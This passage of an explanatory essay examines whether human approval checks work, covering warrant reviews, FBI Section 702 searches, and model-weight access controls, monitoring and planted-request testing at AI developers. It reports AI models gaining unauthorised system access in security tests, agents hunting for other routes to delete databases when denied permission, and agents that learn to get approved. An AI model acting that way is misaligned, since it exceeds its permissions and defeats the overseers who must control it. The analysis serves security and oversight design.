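Judges get little feedback on their mistakes. None of the judges the researchers spoke to described a routine way to learn whether the searches they approved had found anything. Defendants can challenge the evidence in court, but in an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, they tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. A judge could therefore approve weak applications for years without finding out about a problem.

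Experience may make this worse. Judges approved applications about 13 seconds faster for each additional year on the bench, after the researchers controlled for other factors. Experienced judges may be better at finding the important facts, or they may be habituated to applications that look alike. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that senior judges choose shifts with simpler cases.

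### The response to the study

The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article had some inaccuracies and problems with its methods. During the research, some judges reported that the software had logged them out mid-review, which might have restarted the clock and made the review look shorter than it was. The researchers found no sign of this but concede that their data probably wouldn't have revealed it.

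A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, notes that very few studies have measured how the warrant process works, so there is little other research to check the article's results against. The Utah data end in January 2020, and practices may have changed since.

De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a compulsory minimum review time would help, because a judge could leave the document open without reading it. They suggest random audits by another judge, and group reviews in which judges and defence lawyers look at past decisions and what the searches found. Courts could also show judges their own review times. Judges who spoke to the researchers were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on each one.

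### Searching communications the government already holds

The FBI can search some of Americans' private communications without getting a judge's approval each time. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the US. If an American exchanges emails with one of them, the agencies may collect the American's messages too. FBI staff can later search this data for a particular American, for example by name or email address. The government calls this a "US person query".

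The official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the FBI's yearly totals, which fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025.

| Year | FBI queries about US persons | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

A senior FBI official attributed the 2023 drop to reforms the bureau made in 2021 and 2022, The Verge reported (Del Valle, 2024). Some of those reforms were already in place in 2022, so the table can't show their full effect.

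The larger percentage fall came in 2024, the year Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The law extended Section 702 for two years, wrote into law several steps the FBI had already taken to make its staff follow the query rules, and banned most searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says that queries remained low in 2025 largely because of technical and policy controls, along with individual caution about applying the new law correctly.

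None of these explanations involves approvers refusing many requests. If refusals alone had caused the fall from 2023 to 2024, approvers would have had to refuse about nine in ten of the queries staff wanted to run. It's much more likely that staff attempted fewer searches. The published totals can't confirm this, because they don't show how many requests approvers refused. They also don't separate the effect of the technical controls from that of the law or of staff becoming more careful.

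### How a changed default can cut requests

A technical control can reduce queries this much without anyone refusing a request. Suppose an agency's staff use one search box for several databases and run 1,000 searches a day about Americans, only 50 of which need the sensitive database. If the software searches that database by default, the database receives all 1,000 queries. Requiring staff to select it would reduce the number to 50, provided they select it only when they need it.

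The other 950 searches still run, but they no longer include the sensitive data. Most of the people running them may not have realised they were searching it before. This protects privacy without depending on an approver's attention, and staff who didn't need the data lose nothing.

It also makes an approver's job easier. Requiring approval for all 1,000 queries would encourage rubber-stamping, but an approver could examine 50. If five of the original 1,000 were improper and all five were among the 50, their share would rise from 0.5% to 10%, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect.

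But those five improper queries remain because a default mainly prevents accidental searches. An employee who wants to read a former partner's messages will select the sensitive database. Staff may also get used to selecting it every time, in case it contains something useful, and the number of queries will then rise again. The 94% fall in queries therefore doesn't mean misuse fell as much.

### What the query counts leave out

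The total can also change for reasons unrelated to how careful staff are. In 2025 the FBI ran 1,081 queries for "discovery", the process of finding material that a party to a court case may be entitled to see, up from 113 in 2024. These queries are one of the exceptions to the ban on searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. If the yearly totals include them, their rise accounts for about half of the increase in 2025. ODNI says their number depends on the court cases under way and can vary widely from year to year.

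ODNI also says that its counting method doesn't change, though it sometimes revises earlier figures. But the count includes only what the agency treats as a query. If staff could find the same messages by filtering data already on their screens, and the software didn't record this as a query, the total would fall even though they read just as much. To judge whether access has fallen, an outside auditor would need to know every way of reaching the data, as well as the number of recorded queries.

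A lower count does make queries easier to check afterwards. At five minutes per check, the FBI would have needed about five full-time reviewers to examine every query from 2022. One reviewer could examine every query from 2025 by spending about two and a half hours on them each working day. The FBI refers possible intentional misconduct to its Inspection Division, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, but someone has to recognise it first.

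## Approving access to model weights at AI developers

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them private and let customers use the model only through a service, so the developer can monitor its use and block dangerous requests.

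A thief who ran the model on their own machines would escape that monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the thief could then have the long, repeated exchanges that most worry the company, in which a model helps somebody build a biological or chemical weapon. The thief could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which Anthropic thinks is probably easy.

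Theft of weights is also permanent, because a developer can't recall a copied file the way it can reset a stolen password. A hospital can at least use later checks to stop an employee from snooping again, but an AI developer that discovers a theft a day later can't get the weights back.

### How the approval works

In 2023 Anthropic proposed that nobody at an AI developer should have standing access to critical production systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The company wanted this rule for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying advanced models, and argued that even new labs without large budgets could follow it.

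According to a policy history from Anthropic (2026), the company planned in October 2024 to end persistent, high-privilege access to model weights by using multi-party authorisation, which requires at least one other person to approve an action. Anyone who needed access would get only the permissions their work required. Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, which should mean fewer people need to request access.

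Anthropic had a system for approving access to model weights in place by May 2025. Suppose an engineer needs to find out why one server's copy of a model gives garbled answers. The engineer logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person must authorise the access at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Security staff have less to monitor because fewer people have access at any moment.

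Anthropic leaves out several details that affect how well this works. It doesn't say how long the access lasts, what the approver sees, or whether the approver must also use a security key. It also doesn't say whether the approver can be a close teammate, who would probably understand the reason for the request but might find it awkward to refuse.

OpenAI built a similar system called AccessManager. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), it sends each request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Policies can be strict or flexible, but storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval, and access to it expires unless renewed. Renewals may add to approval fatigue. A researcher who needs the weights for three months and gets access a week at a time would send 13 nearly identical requests.

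AccessManager also tries to reduce how much access people ask for. An employee searches for the resource they need, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, suggests roles that grant access to it. Suppose a researcher wants to read training logs. A general research role might give access to both the logs and the weights, while a narrower one covers only the logs. If the researcher picks the narrower role, nobody has to judge whether they should have access to the weights, and a mistaken approval does less harm.

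The model may suggest a role that is too broad. OpenAI relies on people to notice this, first the employee making the request and then the approvers, if the role requires multi-party approval. For roles with looser policies, the main human check may be the requester, who has little reason to complain about getting too much access.

Both companies have since updated their policies but added little about approvals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the 2025 protections but allows the specifics to change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. It doesn't specify how many people must approve or who they are.

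In August 2026, after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had reduced standing privileges in its research systems. The announcement is mostly about isolating and monitoring models. In a separate post, OpenAI promised to strengthen weight protections and encryption while it developed a model called Astra.

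### What happens after a mistaken approval

A time limit does little to stop someone who only needs to copy a file. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries one gigabyte per second, copying them takes about 17 minutes, so a single mistaken approval for an hour would allow enough time.

Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying the same terabyte would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice the theft. These sizes and speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish its own. In 2025, the company described its limits as preliminary and expected them eventually to make it very difficult to steal weights undetected. OpenAI blocks outgoing traffic from its research systems except to approved destinations.

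These controls work even if the approver isn't paying attention. But developers sometimes have to move weights for good reasons, such as running a model in another data centre. Somebody then has to authorise the move, and an attacker could try to get approval for a transfer instead.

An employee might also reach the weights without requesting access, by changing the software that handles them. To prevent this, OpenAI requires multi-party approval before deploying new code for its research infrastructure, and Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to weights and security systems. In 2025, Anthropic was also using its Claude models to help review routine changes.

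Claude helped partly by checking minor updates to code that people had already approved. This reduces repeat reviews, but it makes an AI model partly responsible for catching dangerous code added after approval. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude misses such code.

### Employees who can ask for the weights

Anthropic says its 2025 security standard, ASL-3, makes it "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights, including those by criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. A footnote excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or "can request time-limited access" to them. The claim therefore doesn't cover employees who are entitled to use Anthropic's approval system.

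Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group.

These employees still need approval. The exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't promise its controls would stop one of them from stealing the weights. That is realistic, because an insider knows what a normal justification looks like and may know which colleague approves requests quickly, much as Utah police officers knew which judges to avoid.

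But outside attackers often get in by taking over an insider's account, as one commenter on the policy pointed out on the forum LessWrong. An approver may not be able to tell whether a request came from an employee or from a criminal using that employee's laptop. The security key makes this attack harder, but malware could wait until the employee has access and then use that access. Anthropic's promise to stop criminal gangs therefore depends partly on how well it can limit the damage done through the accounts of insiders whose own attacks the promise doesn't cover.

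The same discussion included a dispute over who counts as an insider. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy by running its models in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. An executive at one of those companies could order staff to extract the weights from the machines without sending Anthropic a request. Habryka thought such an attempt unlikely, but pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams and had not excluded its partners' teams.

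Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments and had made no exceptions for them. According to Habryka, Clinton also said the May 2025 exclusion addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, including those at partner companies. He didn't know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead.

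That difference in wording matters because many data-centre staff may be able to reach the machines without having permission to see the weights. Another commenter argued that these staff couldn't extract anything, since Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot see customers' data. Habryka doubted that this would stop a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware. If the commenter is right, the design is stronger than any approval system, because nobody at the cloud company can grant access by mistake.

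The main sections of the 2026 policy don't repeat the insider exclusion, or promise protection from the people it covered. But Anthropic does recommend that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe. Against theft by outsiders, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels proposed by the research organisation RAND.

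Anthropic says it can't commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. That could deter an employee or help identify a thief, but unless the search is very fast, it would detect the theft only after the weights were gone.

### What the companies don't publish

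The approval systems at Anthropic and OpenAI look sensible on paper, but so did the access reviews and hospital audits that turned out to miss a great deal. In the reports and policies described above, neither company says how many requests for weights its approvers receive, how many they refuse or how long they spend on each. Neither publishes the results of any planted requests. These documents therefore don't show whether approvers examine requests or rubber-stamp them.

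Both companies also acknowledge making exceptions but don't say how many. OpenAI writes that research sometimes requires them, and that it uses other controls to compensate. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work, along with better metrics for resolving them on time, so it presumably keeps some count. Even one standing exception that lets a program or a group of staff read the weights without approval could matter more than thousands of careful approvals.

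Planted requests would be the most useful of these missing measures, and both companies already employ people who could run the test. OpenAI uses internal and external "red teams", who imitate attackers to find weaknesses, and Anthropic's 2024 plan included simulated insider attacks. A red team could use a willing employee's account to request weights for a plausible but false reason, and record whether the second person checks. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait, which can expose someone who looks for weights without permission but doesn't test whether an approver would have granted it.

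Companies have good reason to keep some results secret. An attacker who learned that approvers typically take ten seconds, or that they miss half of false requests, would know that a false request was worth trying. OpenAI withholds details of how it detects intruders. But a company could show the figures to an independent reviewer, who could say publicly whether they support its claims.

Anthropic has already set up something close to this. Every three to six months it publishes Risk Reports, which must discuss how effective its protections are. It aims to have outside experts review versions with few or no redactions, and those experts can publish their disagreements with the company. The policy doesn't specifically require Anthropic to give the experts approval figures, though, so they may have to ask. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's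 main procedures, but it doesn't focus on how well they worked, so it could confirm that a required step took place without finding out whether anyone took it seriously.

### When AI agents make the requests

Approvers may cope with requests from a few hundred researchers, but AI agents now do some of the same work and can also need access to sensitive systems. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after someone had misconfigured the test environment.

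The workload can be estimated in the same way as for hospital exceptions. If a developer runs 30,000 agents at once, each agent makes one request an hour, and a person takes 30 seconds to check each request, the developer would need 250 people reviewing at all times. With staff working 40 hours a week, that would require about 1,050 employees. At five minutes per check, which is more realistic for requests involving weights, the developer would need 2,500 people reviewing at a time and about 10,500 employees in total.

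Most agents would never need the weights, however. If only one request in 1,000 involved them, approvers would receive 30 an hour, which three people could review at five minutes per request. The developer would still need another way to handle the remaining 29,970 and to make sure none of them gave an agent an indirect route to the weights.

An automated reviewer could take over the routine requests, but at the error rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's reviewer, people would have to handle about 120 wrongly blocked requests an hour, and about one in six bad requests would get through. Letting through one in six may be acceptable for edits to a project's files, but it's far too many for access to weights.

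OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It already uses automated systems to monitor its most capable models while they work. Detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves.

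Staff get involved only when the system raises an alert. For the most serious alerts, they have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas under request-and-approve a tired approver can let a request through with one click. Staff could still become habituated to alerts if most are false, and OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts they receive.

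Monitoring of this kind is also too slow to protect weights by itself. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. If staff then took another 30 minutes to investigate, an agent could keep working for an hour. Copying the weights took 17 minutes in the earlier example, so OpenAI would have to rely on its network restrictions to keep the copy from leaving.

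## What the cases share, where they differ, and which designs help

Approval loses its value in different ways in different places, so a design that rescues one kind of approver may do nothing for another.

| Case | Approver | Volume | What the approver sees | Cost of refusing | Best available measure | Main route of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone sign-ins | Account's owner | Usually a few prompts per attack | Sometimes a location and an app | Own sign-in may fail | About 1% accept a first request | Mistaking the attacker's prompt for one's own |
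| AI agents | User | Dozens per task | The next command | Work stops | 13.6% of planted commands caught | Repetition, then standing exceptions |
| Access reviews | Manager | 84 decisions each at one company | Often a cryptic permission name | A colleague can't work | 30 of 33 flagged approvals were mistakes | Missing knowledge |
| Digital escorts | Cleared US worker | Unpublished | A short description and the commands | Maintenance stops | None | Missing skill |
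| Hospital emergency access | The requester, perhaps audited later | About half of 100,000 records in one study | The requester's own reason | Treatment may be delayed | Repeat violations: 2% after a warning, 40% without | Exceptions become routine |
| Search warrants | Judge | About four a day per district | One side's sworn account | Extra time and a written reason | Half of reviews took about three minutes or less | Skimming, and reliance on the police |
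| AI model weights | Second employee | Unpublished | A written justification | A colleague waits | None | Unknown |

Heavy workloads don't explain all of these failures. Utah's judges decided quickly even though they received few applications a day on average, and the escorts lacked skill rather than time.

Lopsided feedback is much more common, because refusals usually cause trouble at once and bad approvals tend to stay hidden.

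The measures are too different to rank the cases. Only the sign-in and agent figures come close to a catch rate. A three-minute review or a repeat violation may indicate a problem, but it doesn't show how many bad requests were approved.

### Whether rarity explains the agent results

The three agent studies fit the low-prevalence effect, since people caught a larger share of bad requests when those requests were more common. They refused 13.6% of bad requests in Anthropic's test, where each session contained one. They refused about 60% in Yan's simulated day, where 7 of 18 actions were bad, and between 45% and 76% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half were bad.

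Tiredness during the session can't account for the whole gap. Even early on, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

But in a second comparison within Yan's study, people didn't refuse a larger share of bad requests when bad requests were more common. One group saw only ten requests each, seven of them bad, because an AI model had already let eight harmless actions through. Yan's figures imply that people who saw all 18 actions refused 142 of 238 bad requests (60%), while the group that saw ten refused 166 of 308 (54%). The simplified model of suspicion used earlier, with *d* = 2, predicts a rise from 78% to 92%.

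The six-point drop could be chance. Participants had only ten requests to learn that most were bad, and some may have assumed that the model would stop anything serious. Yan didn't test truly rare bad requests, and the search experiments found the largest losses at rates of 1% or below. Still, this is the closest the agent studies come to changing the share of bad requests while keeping the task the same, and people didn't catch more.

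The kind of request mattered much more. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. A researcher could therefore change the overall catch rate substantially by choosing different bad requests.

Participants' tasks also differed across the three studies. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers to act as reviewers, whose whole task was to look for trouble. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted them. This difference alone might explain much of the gap, and it would matter at work, where most approvers are also trying to get something else done.

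Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of bad requests in future studies. A researcher could randomly assign people to sessions in which 1%, 10% or 50% of commands are dangerous, then show everyone the same test command at the same point. About 30 people per group would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as 13.6% versus 45%.

### Asking less often

Some requests don't need human review. The FBI's changed search default suggests that many can be avoided when people have to select sensitive data deliberately. A sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) can also reduce requests from coding agents, because a command that can't reach anything valuable needs no approval. But Anthropic describes sandboxing as "high-maintenance", since somebody has to configure each new capability. A developer who tires of this work can switch off the permission prompts entirely.

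AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends reserving human decisions for actions with serious consequences. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* lists changing valuable production data, starting a payment and sending sensitive information outside the company as examples. In another post, AWS advises requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

This leaves users time for better prompts. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a day, six of them for irreversible actions. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a user would need about 54 minutes to answer all 200 with only a short description of each, but a little over three minutes to answer just the six with linked evidence about their consequences.

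However, something has to pick out the six. Yan built a program that uses a tool's description to classify whether the tool can, for example, spend money or delete things. In a simulation where the user had banned one of these categories, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Asking the user whenever the program's confidence was low reduced the share of banned tools it missed from 14% to 11%, but increased unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The program's confidence was high for most of the banned tools it missed, so the user would never have been asked about them.

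A fixed prohibition avoids some of this guesswork. If an agent's account has no permission to delete a database, the agent can't delete it through that account, however the program classifies the command. AWS argues that such limits should sit outside the agent, because an attacker's hidden instructions can override what a developer has told the model to refuse. Claude Code's automated reviewer has a weaker kind of prohibition, because an AI model still has to recognise the forbidden action. Anthropic says it designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally.

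Hossain and colleagues suggest giving people the cases that a program can't decide. Their monitoring program returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. In a test with 240 requests, half of them bad, it returned "unknown" for eight, six of which were bad. A person who reviewed only those eight would have little work and good reason to be suspicious. However, that person would never see the seven bad requests that the program missed.

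### Google's restricted tools

Companies can also change what people ask for. Google's chapter on least privilege, in the book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes a goal called "Zero Touch", in which engineers give up direct access to live systems and work through tools that make predictable, controlled changes. Google says this requires extensive automation, new safe interfaces and "resilient multi-party approval systems".

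When the engineer investigating double charges uses just-in-time access, a colleague approves an hour in the orders database and has to trust the engineer with everything the permission allows. With a restricted tool, the engineer would enter an order number and ask for a refund. The tool would check that the order has two identical charges, refund one and record what it did. The company might require a second person's approval only for large batches. That approver would see a request to refund 1,400 customers a total of $32,000, and could compare it with the support ticket.

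A mistyped command can't delete the orders table, because the tool has no such operation. A thief who takes over the engineer's account can refund customers who were charged twice, but gains little by doing so. These protections work even when no approver is paying attention. When the company does require approval, the request is specific enough for the approver to judge.

Somebody has to build and maintain a tool for every routine job, which is easier for Google than for a company with forty engineers. Faults that no tool covers will still occur, often during an outage, so the company also needs emergency access. If the approval system fails in the same outage, nobody can authorise the repair, which is presumably one reason Google wants that system to be resilient.

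Restricted tools also move some of the risk to the people who write them. An engineer who can change the refund tool can change what it permits, so another person has to review the code. Reviewing code is usually a better use of human attention than approving each use of the tool, since the code should change far less often than people use it. But the company has to close any gaps in code review that let engineers approve their own changes, such as the ability to add code after the review.

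A second approver helps only by catching bad requests that the first one misses. Two approvers who each catch half of the bad requests will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. Colleagues with the same training who see the same one-line description are likely to miss many of the same requests, so a company may gain more from a different kind of check than from another approver.

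### Planting false threats

Airport baggage screeners face much the same problem as access approvers, because almost every bag is harmless. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software in the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener spots the weapon and presses a button, the machine shows that it was fake. The machine also promptly notifies screeners when they miss one, which is feedback that access approvers almost never receive. The airport uses the results to calculate a catch rate for each screener.

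A good score on false images doesn't prove that the images make screeners better. An airport would have to test that by comparing screeners who see them regularly with screeners who don't. The best evidence that the images help comes from the laboratory experiments described earlier, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but caused more false alarms. At an airport, more false alarms would mean searching more innocent people's bags.

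The same idea could work for access requests. If testers planted 200 bad requests a year among the forty engineers' 10,000, bad requests would make up about 2% of the total instead of 0.1%. In the simplified model, with *d* = 2, the catch rate would rise from under 1% to about 18%, and approvers would wrongly refuse about 17 good requests a year instead of almost none. The model exaggerates how badly people do when targets are rare, so the real gain might be smaller, but planting adds only 2% to the workload.

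Testers should also vary the requests they plant. Players of the baggage game missed most of the very rare items, so practice on one kind of threat may not carry over to another. If every planted request has a false ticket number, approvers may get good at checking ticket numbers but still approve a request with a genuine ticket and far too broad a permission. The software must also ensure that approving a planted request grants no access.

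Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in an agent's work and using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. An employer would need to be careful about acting on individual scores. If the forty engineers also approve one another's requests, 200 planted requests give each of them only five. That is far too few to judge one person, since someone who catches half of all bad requests has about a one in five chance of catching at most one of the five. The full 200 are enough to measure the group's catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

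### Choosing approvers and ending exceptions

Planted requests can reveal that an approver is failing, but they can't give the approver the skills they lack. An escort who fails every test needs to be replaced by someone qualified. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to choose overseers who have the expertise to judge the work and don't benefit from approving it.

These two aims can conflict. The person who best understands a request is often a teammate who wants the project finished. The conflict is even sharper for someone using a coding agent, who wants the task done but is also supposed to stop it if necessary. Having an independent expert review every command would be impractical, but it might be reasonable for a few irreversible ones.

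Some Utah police officers shopped around for lenient judges. A company can at least stop requesters from doing the same with approvers by having software pick one at random from several qualified colleagues.

Standing exceptions need an end date because people forget them. A developer who writes an allow-rule for one afternoon's work may still have it a year later. But expiry dates create more requests. A company with 100 exceptions that each last 90 days would have to review about 400 renewals a year, and many would look identical. It could let unused exceptions lapse and ask approvers to renew only those still in use, showing them how often each was used and for what. An accountant who needs a permission once a year would then have to request it again, which seems a minor inconvenience. The argument for expiry dates is based on observing how exceptions build up, though, and a trial might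 find that approvers rubber-stamp the renewals too.

### The dispute over repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, doubts that people can stay good at approving agents' actions. He told The Register that they do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares these approvers to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day and gradually stop after weeks of false ones.

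Brandwine attributes this to the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people in an organisation growing so used to breaking their own safety rules that it no longer seems wrong. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* discusses the idea using a 2014 plane crash in which the pilots had repeatedly ignored procedures, checklists and warning signs. Habituation happens to one person, so a new approver starts without it, but normalized deviance can spread to newcomers. Someone who joins a team where everybody clicks "approve" may learn to do the same within a day.

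Amazon instead combines limits with accountability. It forbids some destructive actions outright, caps each agent's permissions, and generates narrower rules for each task. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records both the agent and the employee it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the step that caused it.

Amazon would keep approval where it is absolutely necessary, according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, a Romanian report on Brandwine's comments. That matches AWS's written advice.

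His claim about declining attention has good support from the app-store experiment and Anthropic's planted commands, though neither measured professional approvers over months. There is also some evidence for limits that fit the task. Hossain and colleagues found that their automatic blocking worked about as well with a second AI model as with the first, cutting the second model's harmful runs from 58 of 120 to seven. A rule about what the user had allowed was much more useful than a general list of dangerous actions. When the researchers stopped the program from comparing actions with the user's own instructions, the first model's harmful runs rose from six to 27, and false alarms in a separate set of 120 tests rose from five to 15.

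The evidence for accountability is more mixed. The warning emails in the US hospital trial seemed to work, but the hospital sent them only after detecting a violation, which would be too late for stolen model weights. Brandwine himself notes that agents don't fear losing a job or going to jail, so any deterrence has to work through the people who deploy them. Deployers may not be able to predict what an agent will do. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it, and look for another way if they lack permission. AWS warns that asking for too many approvals shifts liability to reviewers "placed in a position to fail". Holding deployers responsible for agents they can't predict could put them in the same position.

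Mitchell and colleagues accept that approvers get worse, and they also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need judgement. But they would do much more to keep approvers skilled and attentive. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires, because people who hand over their work get less practice at it. They therefore want approvers to have regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and prompts that make them think before they approve.

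Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other things, having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For an access request, software could show the approver the support ticket about double charges and ask what access the job needs. The approver might choose "read orders", and the software would then reveal that the engineer has asked to read and change every table. The approver would have to explain the difference to themselves, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking a button. For high-stakes decisions, Mitchell and colleagues also suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

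They list these ideas from earlier research but don't test them on access requests. Results from other settings are mixed. Breaks seemed to help the students in the app-store experiment, but slowing people down didn't help them find rare targets. Written answers can also become a formality, as they did at the insurance company. Asking for a view first seems more promising than asking for a reason afterwards, because software can compare the answer with the request, but someone would need to test this with planted requests.

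Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people keep approving at the same rate while spending less and less time on each review. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent takes actions a person is supposed to authorise, whereas a search engine returns results for the person to evaluate. They are responding to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they once learned how far to trust search engines. Experience doesn't reliably make approvers more careful, since a third of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said it had made them less careful.

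Others defend approval for the deterrence and the record that Barrett and colleagues describe. The Utah officers cared how strict a judge was, which suggests that approval can influence requesters, but some responded by finding another judge. A name in a log gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't show whether that person had a real chance to refuse. The Next Web reports that IBM, which wants people to be accountable throughout AI development, calls putting a human in the loop "liability laundering".

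Rubber-stamping also complicates AWS's plan for giving agents more autonomy. AWS suggests recording each recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome. If people consistently agree with the agent on a type of operation, the company can switch from approving those operations in advance to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually to full autonomy. But an approver who has stopped reading also agrees almost every time. The recorded outcomes would reveal mistakes that cause visible damage, but not a quiet data leak. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in training, where developers who treat hasty approvals as a sign of success may end up with agents that are better at getting approved. Before a company stops asking for approval, it could plant bad recommendations among the real ones to check whether its approvers' agreement means anything.
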